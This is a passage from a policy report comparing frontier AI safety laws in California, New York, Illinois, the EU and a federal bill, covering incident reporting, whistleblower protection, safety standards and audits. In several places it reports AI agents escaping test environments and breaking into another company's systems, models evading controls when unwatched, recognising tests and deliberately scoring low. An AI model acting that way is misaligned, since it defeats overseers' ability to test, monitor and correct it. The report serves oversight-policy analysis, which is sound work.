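| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | Disputed |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority | Doubtful, as in California |
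| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Under secretary of commerce | Yes, as a loss of control |
| AB 1 (bill) | 24 hours; one hour if lives are at imminent risk | State government; in urgent cases, an authority | Yes, according to its author's office |

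### What starts the clock

The shorter the deadline, the more its starting point matters. Suppose a model that Developer A is testing gets into a hospital's booking system and delays an operation, which injures a patient. The system is working again before A notices, so nobody is in further danger. A's security team sees an alert on Monday 1 March. By 10 a.m. on Tuesday there is evidence in the logs that A's model was responsible, and the team confirms it at 4 p.m. on Thursday.

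SB 53 counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The date of discovery could be Tuesday or Thursday, so the report would be due on 17 or 19 March, and the difference hardly matters. If AB 1's 24 hours also ran from discovery, A would have to report by Wednesday morning on one reading and by Friday afternoon on the other, a gap of 54 hours, which is more than twice the deadline.

New York's wording is better. Gluck explains that the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A's deadline would therefore be 10 a.m. on Friday, and A could not postpone it by prolonging the investigation.

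A reporting deadline that runs from when a developer discovers an incident favours developers that do not look for incidents. If OpenAI's agents could break out for months before July, a shorter deadline alone would have achieved little. The drafter can require developers to monitor models during training and testing, as OpenAI has suggested, and run the deadline from when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have noticed the incident.

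Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to SB 53's deadline because a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. But the state's form requires only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The objection better supports reporting in stages. Under the EU's Code, the developer sends an initial report, then updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A law can reasonably require a first notice of a few sentences within 24 hours, but it should allow more time for an explanation of the cause.

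AB 1's one-hour deadline for threats to life requires a company to have someone on duty who can report an incident without waiting for lawyers. The agency receiving the report must also have someone on duty. California's Office of Emergency Services is a good choice in this respect because it already staffs a warning centre day and night for fires, earthquakes and chemical spills.

### Who learns about the incident

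In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Hugging Face could therefore have reported the July attack itself. But SB 53 does not require a developer to warn a company whose systems its model has broken into, even though the victim may be the only one able to limit the damage. A drafter could add a duty to notify victims as soon as the developer identifies them.

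The office or the Attorney General may send reports to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's regulator has similar discretion. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports sent to the federal government, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office.

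The public learns much less, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and instead requires a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary covers only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, so it could leave out the July attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, if the state still believes that the attack did not qualify.

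There are good reasons to delay publication until the developer has fixed the problem, since describing an unrepaired weakness would help other attackers. The law could require the regulator to publish an account of each serious incident, naming the company, within a fixed period such as 90 days after the repair. Withholding the name achieves little when the law covers only a handful of companies and the press can guess which one was involved.

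### Near misses and the volume of reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, in line with safety research in other fields, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged for AI by July 2025. The case for including them is strong where disasters are rare and severe, because a regulator that waits for 50 casualties has no incidents to learn from before a disaster happens.

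Requiring developers to report every attempt by an AI agent to get around a control could produce too many reports for a small office to assess. Suppose five developers each run a million agent tasks a day inside the company, and the agent tries to get around a control in 1 task out of 100,000. That makes 50 attempts a day, or about 18,000 a year. If each report took an official four hours to assess, the state would need about 40 people to assess them all. The California Legislature expected all of SB 53's duties to cost the Office of Emergency Services perhaps "the low millions of dollars annually". If developers reported only the attempts that succeeded, and 1 in 1,000 did, there would be 18 reports a year, and one official could assess them in about two weeks.

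Ziosi lists how to triage incident information among the early choices California still has to make. Europe faces the same constraint, since the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when its new powers began. The numbers in the example are invented, but they suggest that developers could report every successful escape or break-in individually and at once, and send the failed attempts as a monthly table of counts by type, with a few examples. The regulator could then ask about any type that was becoming more common.

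Even a good count of incidents can mislead. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer under pressure to report fewer escapes might train a model that no longer tries to escape, or one that tries only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in both cases.

Reports also create legal risk for the company that files them. SB 53 keeps them from the public, but does not stop the Attorney General from using them as evidence that the developer broke its own framework. A cautious lawyer will therefore read the definition of an incident narrowly and keep the description of what happened short. A wider definition makes this conflict between candour and legal risk more frequent. Candour is most useful for near misses, but it is also easiest to withhold there.

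Aviation deals with the problem by treating near misses and accidents differently. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for unintentionally breaking a rule, though not for a crime or an accident. Accidents go to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence. *Congress moves at tech pace* credits this arrangement with keeping attention on safety instead of blame.

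NASA's reporting system would need changes to work for AI developers. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but if a regulator oversees only five developers, others could easily work out which one filed a report. Pilots also share the danger of a crash, whereas an AI company may profit from releasing a model whose risks fall on others. Full immunity would therefore be too generous. A statute could instead bar the state from using a prompt and complete near-miss report as evidence for a penalty, but let it use evidence found elsewhere. This protection would not cover incidents that affected anyone outside the company.

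### Protecting staff in California

If a company conceals an incident, its staff may be the only people who can report it. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected legal violation, and violations of SB 53 now count. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, calls this a major gain. An employee who reasonably believes the company has failed to report an incident, or has misled the public about its safety framework, is protected when telling the state.

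SB 53 also protects warnings about dangers that break no law, but only when they come from a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law protects warnings made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, and managers or covered colleagues with the power to act. It does not list the Office of Emergency Services, even though that agency handles incidents.

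If a covered employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can block the retaliation while the case continues and can award legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and inform officers and directors about the reports every quarter, except any who are accused.

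The incident definition affects how far these protections reach. Suppose an engineer on Developer A's product team learns that a model broke into another company's systems three weeks ago and that A told nobody. If the event was a critical safety incident, A has missed its reporting deadline and the engineer can safely report that. If it was not, A may have broken no law, and a product engineer is probably not a covered employee. The engineer would still be protected if they made an honest and reasonable mistake about the law, but the mistake is harder to call reasonable once the state has said publicly that a similar attack did not count as a critical safety incident.

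AB 1's broader definition would reduce this problem, because more failures to report would be violations. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says the bill also strengthens whistleblower protections, but does not explain how in its summary.

Contractors are the largest group without protection. Legislators removed them from the bill in September 2025, although LawAI points out that developers often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Outside evaluation companies aren't protected either, so both can lose their contracts for reporting the dangerous behaviour they were hired to find. AB 1 would make this gap more important by placing state-assigned evaluators inside developers, where a company could retaliate by restricting their access.

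The fine for retaliation is also small, at most $10,000 per violation. Developer A, with $20 billion of revenue a year, takes in that much every 16 seconds. A lawsuit for damages deters more strongly, but the employee has to bring it.

The trade groups that opposed SB 53's reporting deadline also objected to a whistleblower rule for one industry. They argued that existing law was enough and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective. Existing law is not enough, because it protects reports of illegal conduct and much of what can go wrong with a frontier model is legal. The complaint about vagueness is better founded, but vagueness also hurts employees. LawAI fears that staff will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a risk could kill more than 50 people. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition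 of a covered employee as too narrow. The rule would be clearer and wider if it protected anyone who works on a frontier model and dropped the casualty threshold for warnings.

### New York, Europe and the federal bill

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, so New York does not require an anonymous internal channel or a notice telling staff of their rights. The state's general whistleblower law partly makes up for this. LawAI describes it as broader than California's, since it extends to contractors and protects warnings about a serious danger to even one person. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore be safer speaking up than one doing the same work in California.

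The EU's AI Office runs a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI providers. The EU whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Covering relatives matters because couples in the industry often work for competing laboratories. However, the directive protects only people who report breaches of EU law, not those who warn about dangers that break no law. An engineer in California could use the channel, but European rules would probably not prevent an American employer from dismissing them.

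Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the gap more precisely. The bill's confidential reporting system would accept incident reports from the public, including employees, but nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee who used it. The earlier discussion draft protected workers across the industry and barred companies from making them sign away those protections. The bill's sponsors could restore that language without changing the rest of the bill.

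## Setting the safety standard that developers must meet

A regulator can learn what a developer has done from its safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, but needs a safety standard to judge whether that was enough. A drafter can write the standard as a prescribed measure, a required process, a required outcome or a general duty. This choice largely determines what the state has to prove when a developer violates the standard.

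### Four ways to write a standard

The sample clauses below all address the danger that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon.

| Type | Sample clause | What the regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed measure | The developer shall run a filter that blocks requests for help in producing any pathogen on the state's list. | The filter was missing or switched off |
| Required process | Before release, the developer shall test the model for biological risks, estimate the remaining risk and record why it considers that risk acceptable. | The developer skipped a step or did it incompetently |
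| Required outcome | The developer shall not release a model whose yearly chance of contributing to a biological attack with more than 50 victims exceeds 1 in 100,000. | The risk was above the limit |
| General duty | The developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its models from contributing to a biological attack. | A careful developer would have done something that this one did not |

The prescribed measure is the easiest to enforce. The state could check Developer A's logs to see whether the filter was running, and would not have to show that anyone was in danger. But A would comply even if users could get past the filter by writing in another language, and A would still have to run a filter after someone had invented a better safeguard. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was a rule of this type. Such rules work best for precautions unlikely to go out of date, such as keeping logs or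 requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's weights.

A law that requires a process leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, which may follow every step and still reach the wrong conclusion, or complete the steps only on paper. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has released a sample safety framework with example wording and blanks for a company to fill in. This helps a small developer that has never written a framework, but a careless company could copy the wording with few changes. The law therefore has to require developers to do the work competently as well as produce the document.

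AB 1's duty to assess a model for catastrophic risk before internal use and release is a process requirement. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan describes the duty without naming a level of risk at which a developer would have to stop. A clause that required only an assessment would let a developer find a high risk, record it and go ahead.

A standard that requires an outcome comes closest to what the public wants from the law, and it lets the developer choose how to achieve that outcome. But it is hard to prove whether a developer has met it, because nobody can observe a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000. The state would produce one estimate and the developer a lower one, so whichever side had the burden of proof would probably lose. A drafter can put that burden on the developer by requiring it to show before release that the risk is below the limit.

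### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

SB 1047 used a general duty. An earlier draft would have required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a critical harm. In August 2024, Senator Wiener changed the standard to reasonable care, which depends on the developer's efforts rather than its confidence in the result.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party is careless if it omits a precaution for which

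B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose extra biological testing would cost A $20 million and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the testing saves an average of $100,000 and A may skip it. If the catastrophe is a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion, the testing saves $100 million and A must do it. But if A's expert persuades the court that the reduction is only 1 in 100,000, the saving falls to $10 million and A wins. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to say which expert is right.

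A general duty has the advantage of becoming stricter as knowledge improves. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs did without them. Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. Under a general duty, a developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals had skipped the same test. The disadvantage is that a developer might learn what the duty required only from a judgment years later, possibly after a catastrophe.

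New York's original RAISE Act was stricter, requiring reasonable safeguards and also barring the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised this approach for giving the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it. The ban depended on the model's risk rather than the developer's conduct, so a developer that tested its model thoroughly but missed a dangerous ability could have broken the law despite taking reasonable care.

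The 2026 amendment removed that prohibition, so none of the three enacted state laws now sets a general duty of safety for frontier models. People who are harmed can still sue under ordinary negligence law.

### The EU's duties and the legal force of its Code

The EU's statute sets general duties, and a separate document gives the details. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces the statutory text in *Article 55*. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and give the model and its hardware adequate cybersecurity.

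Article 55 does not specify how far a developer has to reduce a risk. On a literal reading, a company that cut the chance of a disaster from 10 per cent to 9 per cent would have mitigated the risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. The Commission describes it as a voluntary tool written by independent experts.

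Following the Code helps a developer to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken that article. Breaking the Code is likewise only evidence that a developer has broken Article 55. A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies would write at the Commission's request, would have more legal force, because a developer that met it would be presumed to comply with the duties it covered. No such standard exists yet for these models. A developer that uses neither the Code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

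Twenty-six companies signed the Code at the start, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta said it would not sign. The safety chapter applies to few of the signatories, since the experts who drafted it assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

The AI Act once gave the Commission a stronger means of dealing with companies that refuse to sign the Code. The Commission could give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have made the Code the only accepted way to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments from July, removed that power from *Article 56*. The Commission can still write common rules itself if it finds the Code inadequate.

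### The Code's risk process

The Code requires each developer to decide what level of risk is acceptable, justify the choice and keep to it. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer runs light tests throughout a model's life and a full process before release. For Developer A, the full process would work like this:

1. A identifies the risks. It must consider four that the Code names (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), look for others, and write scenarios of how each might cause harm.
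2. A analyses each risk. It tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, including open-ended tests for abilities that nobody expected. It also studies past incidents and forecasts, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. A decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For the four named risks it compares the results with tiers of capability that it has defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. A has to add a safety margin for weak tests, for later improvements in the model and for safeguards that may fail.
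4. A acts on the decision. If the risk is acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the process.

The safety margin often decides whether a developer must add safeguards before releasing a model. Suppose developer A's next tier for biology begins at 60 points on a test and its new model scores 45. With a margin of 10 points, A treats the score as 55 and releases the model with its existing safeguards. With a margin of 20 points, A treats the score as 65 and must first add the safeguards that its framework sets for the higher tier. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and leaves A to choose the number.

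This standard is still firmer than SB 53's, which does not require the developer to justify its thresholds or add a margin. Under the Code, the AI Office sees A's reasons and can challenge weak ones. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is unclear how weak a justification must be for a court to reject it.

The Code is more concrete about security. An appendix lists protections for model weights, and a developer that departs from the list must use others that achieve the same aim and explain them in its model report. American drafters could copy this arrangement, because it gives officials a list they can check quickly and doesn't force a company to keep an inferior measure.

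### Minimum requirements under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks through the usual federal rulemaking process, which includes publishing a draft and considering public comments, and would then review the rules at least once a year. The department would have 180 days to write the rules, and the first frameworks would be due a year after enactment. If the department met its deadline, companies would have about six months to adapt.

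The bill leaves unclear how strict the rules could be. They must address a list of topics, but in the U.S. House of Representatives text that list covers "information relating to how such developer carries out" its assessments and safeguards. The under secretary might read this as authority to set a maximum success rate for attacks on a model's safeguards. A developer could reply that Congress had authorised rules about what the document must describe, not about how safe the model must be. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The sponsors could settle the point by adding one sentence saying that the minimum requirements may include tests, pass marks and particular safeguards.

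The bill also contains an outcome standard, which licensed verifiers would apply to the largest developers. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the mitigation is acceptable.

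A model with an expected harm of $10 billion would pass the bill's test if its total benefits were greater, even if a $10 million safeguard could halve the risk. Reasonable care would require that safeguard because it would prevent an average of $5 billion in harm. The bill's test also allows a more profitable model to be more dangerous, even though many of the people at risk may get none of the benefit. A better definition would require both that the benefits outweigh the risk and that the developer has taken every precaution worth its cost.

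The bill also does not clearly prohibit A from releasing a model that fails the test. A would have to tell the verifier how it intended to respond, but that part of the bill penalizes conduct such as refusing access, failing to submit reports and making misstatements. Unless a catastrophe were imminent, A could disagree with the verifier's finding and proceed with the release. If Congress wants the standard to bind developers directly, it needs to explicitly prohibit such releases.

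### Turning a vague duty into a test

Suppose a statute requires developers to "adequately mitigate biological misuse risk". To enforce this against A, a regulator would have to specify who might misuse the model, how much help is too much and how reliable the safeguards must be. A testable version might read:

> The developer shall test whether access to the model without its safeguards helps people who have a biology degree, but no training with pathogens, to complete a set of laboratory planning tasks. The developer shall not release the model unless it shows with 95 per cent confidence either that the model without safeguards raises these people's success rate by less than 10 percentage points over internet search alone, or that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to obtain such help get past the safeguards.

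The tasks would use harmless stand-ins, because nobody can test the real thing by letting volunteers make a pathogen.

Testing the first part of the rule takes a bigger study than one might expect. If A recruits 40 people for each group, and 4 succeed with internet search and 8 with the model, the success rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent. But the margin of error on that 10-point rise is about 15 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 25 points. A would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point rise. The sample rule puts the burden of proof on A, which gives it a reason to run a larger study. If the regulator had to prove the rise, a small study would protect A.

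The second part depends on simple statistics. If the true success rate of an attack is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed, A therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

Even then, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If A closed an account after three blocked requests, the chance would fall to 0.3 per cent, unless the attacker opened new accounts. A better rule would measure what a persistent attacker can achieve with the whole system.

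### Where measurement fails

The 3,000 attempts are evidence only about the kinds of attack the testers tried, and real attackers look for others. If someone posts online a phrasing that works half the time, anyone who uses it will succeed half the time, even though A's test result was accurate. Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities, because testers with poor software or too little time will get less out of the model than a skilled user later does. The Code requires a safety margin for weaknesses such as this one, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

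Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to do this, and for years the cars ran cleanly in the laboratory and emitted far more on the road. A model could learn to do it in training without anyone intending it. If A's model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 attempts would be informative, and A could not tell which ones. Those 300 would support a limit of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. A model might also deliberately score low in a test of its biological knowledge.

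A model can also treat real systems as part of a test, as Claude models did in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed. After the Volkswagen scandal, European regulators began measuring emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. A frontier AI law can similarly require developers to check samples of real use, inside the company and after release, and compare them with test results. Sampling would not catch a model that behaved badly only in very rare circumstances.

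Even a perfect measurement could not show that 1 in 1,000 was strict enough. Other industries have agreed on such numbers. Aircraft designers aim to keep the chance of a failure that would destroy the plane to about one in a billion per flight hour, and the American nuclear regulator's goal for core damage is about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Engineers can check these figures against the failure rates of parts and decades of operation.

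There is no comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks and no agreed limit on their risk. The FRONTIER Act does not set a number, and the Code leaves the choice to each developer. Suppose a legislature accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a frontier model would contribute to a catastrophic attack. Divided equally among five developers, that would allow each a chance of 1 in 50,000. To turn this into a pass mark for A's safeguards, an official would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them would seek help from A's model, and how often an attack would succeed only because of that help. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

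The safety standard would be partly a guess, and the regulator should say so when setting it. Even a rough standard gives officials something to enforce, and they can tighten it as evidence improves. But how much risk people should bear in return for the technology's benefits is a political question, and lawmakers should not leave it to developers by default.

### Who should write the details

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues against putting technical standards in a statute. He expects today's criteria to become wrong or irrelevant, and thinks the model may stop being the right thing to regulate as customers adapt models for their own purposes. He prefers the FRONTIER Act's approach of letting licensed private verifiers judge whether each company's framework is adequate. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack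 Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

That is a good reason to keep the details out of a statute, but an agency, rather than private verifiers, could write them. If each verifier used its own methods, two developers with equally dangerous models might face different standards, and both would have a reason to choose the more lenient verifier. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let federal agencies turn the best practices in companies' commitments into minimum safety measures. This would keep technical detail out of the statute but give every developer the same minimum. The scoring by Stelling and colleagues suggests that such a minimum could be well above most companies' current practice.

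An agency may still struggle to keep up with developers. The EU's Code took about nine months to draft and missed its statutory deadline by more than two months. The chairs of its safety chapter recommended reviewing it every two years or so, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases. Developers release new models several times a year, so a test chosen at one review could be useless long before the next. The agency could keep the duties stable and put the tests and pass marks in an annex, which it could change after a short consultation.

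The best law would probably impose a general duty of reasonable care and have an agency set specific minimum requirements. The specific requirements give the regulator violations it can prove, and the general duty covers dangers that nobody foresaw. Meeting the minimum requirements should count in a developer's favour without giving it immunity. If compliance gave immunity, a developer that discovered a new danger in March could lawfully ignore it until the agency updated its rules in October.

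Developers will want to influence the rules, and the drafters need their knowledge. In the EU, almost 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on the Code, but the developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants mostly had to rely on written comments and four large online meetings, although they could ask for a private meeting. The chairs did not need the developers' consent to the text, but the Code was voluntary and would have achieved little if the leading developers had refused to sign it. This gave those developers bargaining power, which the loss of the general-validity clause has probably increased for the next revision.

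It is hard to tell how much the developers changed the drafts, because the chairs had to promise not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030. Federal rulemaking in the United States is more open. Comments go on a public record, the agency has to respond to the important ones, and companies and advocacy groups can challenge the final rule in court, though lawsuits can also delay the rule. A statute can achieve much of this openness by requiring whoever writes the standard to disclose its meetings with developers and explain each major change between drafts. The statute should also let the regulator adopt the standard without the companies' agreement.

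## Checking compliance through auditors, evaluators and government tests

A regulator that has set a safety standard needs independent evidence that developers meet it. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* reports that leading AI companies typically test their own models or hire contractors to do so. A law can instead require the developer to hire an auditor, choose a government-licensed verifier, or give access to a state-assigned evaluator. It can also have a public body run the tests.

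### Who selects the checker and who pays

A compliance auditor checks whether a company has done what the law and its own safety framework require. A verifier, as the FRONTIER Act uses the term, also judges whether the framework is good enough. King compares the first job to checking that a student's essay is complete and on topic, and the second to judging its arguments.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Who receives the findings | After a bad finding |
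|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor (SB 1047, Illinois) | Developer | Developer | Records needed to check compliance | Developer, then the state | Attorney General may sue |
| Licensed verifier (FRONTIER Act) | Developer, from those with a licence | Developer | Unredacted material at any time | Developer and under secretary together | Referral within 72 hours if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Embedded evaluator (AB 1) | State | Not specified in the author's summary | Works inside the company | Not specified in the author's summary | State may issue an emergency order |
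| Public test (EU, Article 92) | AI Office | Commission | The model, including its source code | Commission | Commission may require changes |
| Voluntary test (UK and US institutes) | Institute and developer, by agreement | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to | Developer; the institute publishes some results | No legal consequence |

According to LegiPlex, SB 1047 would have required a developer to keep the full audit report for as long as its model was available, plus five years. But the developer would have hired the auditor each year, and could have switched to a different one after a critical report.

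The FRONTIER Act leaves the choice with the developer but requires verifiers to be licensed. Developer A would need a yearly compliance audit as well as a licensed verifier, because its tier also carries the duties of the tier below. The compliance auditor would need basic competence but no licence. The verifier could subcontract specialised tests but would remain responsible for them. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office notes that the verifier could not make material misrepresentations in its reports.

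Every six months, the verifier would send its assessment to A and to the under secretary of commerce at the same time. If A received it first, A could press for softer wording before any official read it. A could still press for changes to a draft, so the law should also require the verifier to keep its drafts for the regulator to inspect.

The bill does not clearly oblige A to act on a bad finding unless a catastrophe is imminent. Even Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of verification, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

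According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AB 1 would have the state make the choice instead of the developer. An evaluator who works inside the company can watch training and internal use as they happen, whereas a yearly auditor has to reconstruct them from records. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments for months before the attack on Hugging Face, and an auditor due the following January would have found out too late. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue more generally for continuing evaluation over occasional checks, because short-term tests reveal little about how a system performs in real use.

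### Tests by public bodies

Government testers do not depend on a developer for repeat business. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model when it cannot tell from the developer's documents whether the model complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model's programming interface or source code. The office has a small staff, so it will have to use this power selectively.

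The UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with the developers. In 2024 the British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In most cases they got past the safeguards they tested, but this finding had no legal effect on the release. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their results four weeks later.

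A developer may share more with testers who cannot punish it, which is the best argument for keeping these tests voluntary. But if the tests are voluntary, testers have the least power when a developer has something to hide, because it can refuse them access.

King would leave CAISI without regulatory authority and have it supply testing methods that officials and private verifiers could share. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2029. Shared methods would make verifiers easier to compare, but they would not replace a public team able to repeat a verifier's work.

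### Illinois's yearly audit

AEI finds that all three state laws include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's main addition is the outside audit. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required independent audits, starting in 2030, but the bill's author dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's annual audit requirement, which begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor, who must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied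 and, if not, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

Such an audit would reveal if Developer A had run only 12 of the 20 network-intrusion exercises its framework promised, but it would be of little use if the framework had promised only "appropriate" testing.

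An auditor who concludes that A has "substantially complied" also does not have to list smaller deviations, although several together may show that A's controls are failing. Requiring every report to list all deviations would add almost no burden.

A harder problem is that the act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which mostly do not exist for AI safety. An accountant can look up accepted ways of sampling a company's invoices, but nobody has agreed how many attacks on a model's safeguards make an adequate sample. Governments are still working on the basics. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* lists agreed practices for automated tests and the questions that remain open.

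Miles Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. A statute could specify the required level. If it doesn't, A's auditor could rely on summaries A's staff prepared and still call the result an audit.

The Illinois House passed the act by 110 votes to none, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed it. The endorsement suggests that a compliance audit is workable for a large developer. It may also reflect how much control the developer keeps, since it writes the framework and chooses the auditor.

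California has begun by setting rules for those who check compliance. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a scheme for recognising independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Fathom sponsored an earlier proposal that would have had auditors check whether systems met legal requirements and let the best-qualified auditors assess whether systems exceeded them. Legislative analysts for the California State Assembly called the best-qualified auditors "effectively super-auditors".

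The executive order that California published later that month requires the Government Operations Agency to post its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete its first tasks under the auditor law by 1 December. Illinois's first audit period starts a month later, so auditors who want to work in both states will have little time to prepare.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who hires the auditor comes from a study of factory pollution, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator to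 test an alternative.

Their experiment covered 473 factories over two years. A random draw left about half under the existing rules. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned auditors to factories at random
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund
- they sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the readings, a procedure known as back-checking
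- in the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to the accuracy of their reports

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The independent readings showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted the numbers.

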